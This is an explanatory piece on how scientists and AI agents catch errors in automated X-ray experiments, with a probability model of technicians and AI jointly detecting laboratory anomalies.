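In the experiments at Brookhaven, Luthra and colleagues gave AI agents direct access to the data. The sample was a film of tiny rods, and the pattern of scattered X-rays showed how the rods were packed at each spot. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 chose where to measure next, moved the sample and analysed the patterns. One scientist set the goals and could question any of the agents.

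Because the system kept every message, Luthra and colleagues could trace who had introduced each error and who had caught it. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the tracing, and people and two OpenAI models checked samples of its work.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
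| Introduced by the scientist | 5 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (5%) |

The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text in the transcripts but caught about one in seven of these errors. The agents caught the rest, including some of the scientist's own, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The table can't show what share of all errors the team found, because the transcripts don't record errors that everybody missed.

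The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that looked physically wrong. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the program. The agents had all the positions on file, but the lead agent had checked the setting, not how the instrument actually moved.

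The scientist also noticed that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked another agent to compare that measurement with its neighbours. That agent's first program failed to find the peak. The agent then looked at a plot of the overlaid curves, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second program that located it. The team used the peak to decide where to measure next.

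An AI could miss Yanai and Lercher's hidden gorilla the way many of their students did, by never plotting the data. In the X-ray case, the sensor had captured the peak, but the model noticed it only after a person gave it a reason to look. A standing instruction to plot new data and inspect the plot before testing anything might prevent some of these misses.

An AI with access to the raw record may also end up working from a summary. In the second experiment, the lead agent could hold less text at once, and the software condensed its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other two experiments. The more specialised agents caught about half of the errors in that experiment, up from a third in the first. Luthra and colleagues suggest the condensing may be part of the reason, since these agents often had to correct what the lead agent said about their own programs.

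The most direct comparison of a summary with a raw record comes from research done entirely by computer. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which found that flaws in the work of AI scientists were often hard to detect from the finished paper and considerably easier to detect with the full logs and code. A laboratory's files are less complete than a program's logs. Luthra and colleagues also cite a study by Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed what happened during microscope sessions from the recorded events but could not fully recover why decisions were made. An AI will usually have to ask a technician why she stopped a reaction early.

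### Using both channels

Suppose that 5 of every 100 runs contain an anomaly worth knowing about. If a technician notices 60 percent of them and reports half of what she notices, an average of 1.5 of the 5 reach the AI. An AI that reads only the raw record would match this by detecting 30 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how an AI may notice fewer anomalies than the technician and still learn of as many as she reports.

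Catching 30 percent of anomalies may be harder for an AI than GPT-5.2's result on photographs suggests. It found 70 percent of the marked hazards, but those hazards were all in the pictures. If a laboratory's sensors capture half of the anomalies, the model perceives three-quarters of those, and it treats four-fifths of what it perceives as important, it catches exactly 30 percent. With these numbers, a model that never overlooked or dismissed anything would still catch only 50 percent until the laboratory added more sensors.

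The laboratory doesn't have to choose between the two channels. If the technician and the AI each miss 70 percent of anomalies, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same anomaly 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Together they catch 51 percent, or 2.55 of the 5. The gain from using both could be larger or smaller, depending on how far their catches overlap:

| How their catches overlap | Share caught by at least one | Anomalies caught out of 5 |
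|---|---|---|
| The AI catches exactly those she reports | 30% | 1.5 |
| Half the anomalies are hard and both always miss them; each catches 60% of the rest, independently | 42% | 2.1 |
| Their misses are independent | 51% | 2.55 |
| They never catch the same one | 60% | 3.0 |

An AI given the raw record would probably miss some of the same things the technician misses. Some anomalies, such as a slightly contaminated reagent that looks normal, are hard for anyone to detect. If the AI's video comes from a camera on the technician's head, it will miss whatever she doesn't look at. Because the AI wrote the plan she is following, they may also share an expectation that leads both to watch the colonies and ignore the tube. At the beamline, the scientist often worked from plots that an agent had made, so anything the agent left out of a plot would have been hard for either of them to catch.

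Other differences point towards the bottom row of the table. The technician can smell a solvent, while the AI can compare today's temperature log with the last five hundred. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks that people are still better at physical grounding and at the tacit side of experiments, while AI systems can analyse enormous datasets without getting tired. King is not a sceptic about automation, having led the development of Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own yeast experiments. If he is right, a laboratory that replaced the technician with a camera could miss many of the anomalies she would have reported, even if it caught the same number overall.

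If the technician reported everything she noticed, she and the AI would together catch 72 percent, assuming their misses are independent. Doubling the AI's detection rate to 60 percent instead would have the same effect. Persuading her to mention odd things may well be easier than improving the sensors and the model that much, especially if she leaves them out mainly because the form has no space for them.

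Detecting more anomalies usually means raising more false alarms. If the AI wrongly flags 5 percent of the 95 ordinary runs, it will raise nearly five false alarms, or about three for every real anomaly it finds. The technician can dismiss many of them by looking at the plate, if it is still there, but this takes time.

The AI should examine the raw record before it reads her report, and she should write her report before she sees what the AI has flagged, so that their misses are as independent as possible. Otherwise she may look only where the AI tells her to, or the AI may accept "cells looked fine" and pay less attention to the photograph. Once both have finished, each can check the other's findings.

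Keeping the two lists separate also lets the laboratory estimate how many anomalies the technician and the AI both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose the technician and the AI each find 15 real anomalies. If chance alone determines the overlap, the estimated total is 15 × 15 divided by the number that both found. If both found the same 5, the estimate is 45 anomalies, of which they found 25 between them and missed about 20.

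The estimate will be too low if the same anomalies are hard for both the technician and the AI to notice. In the second row of the table, 1,000 runs would contain 50 anomalies, and both would notice about 9 of them. The formula would then give a total of 25, which leaves out all the hard ones. The laboratory can check for this by planting a few subtle anomalies, such as a slightly contaminated reagent, and counting how many appear on either list.
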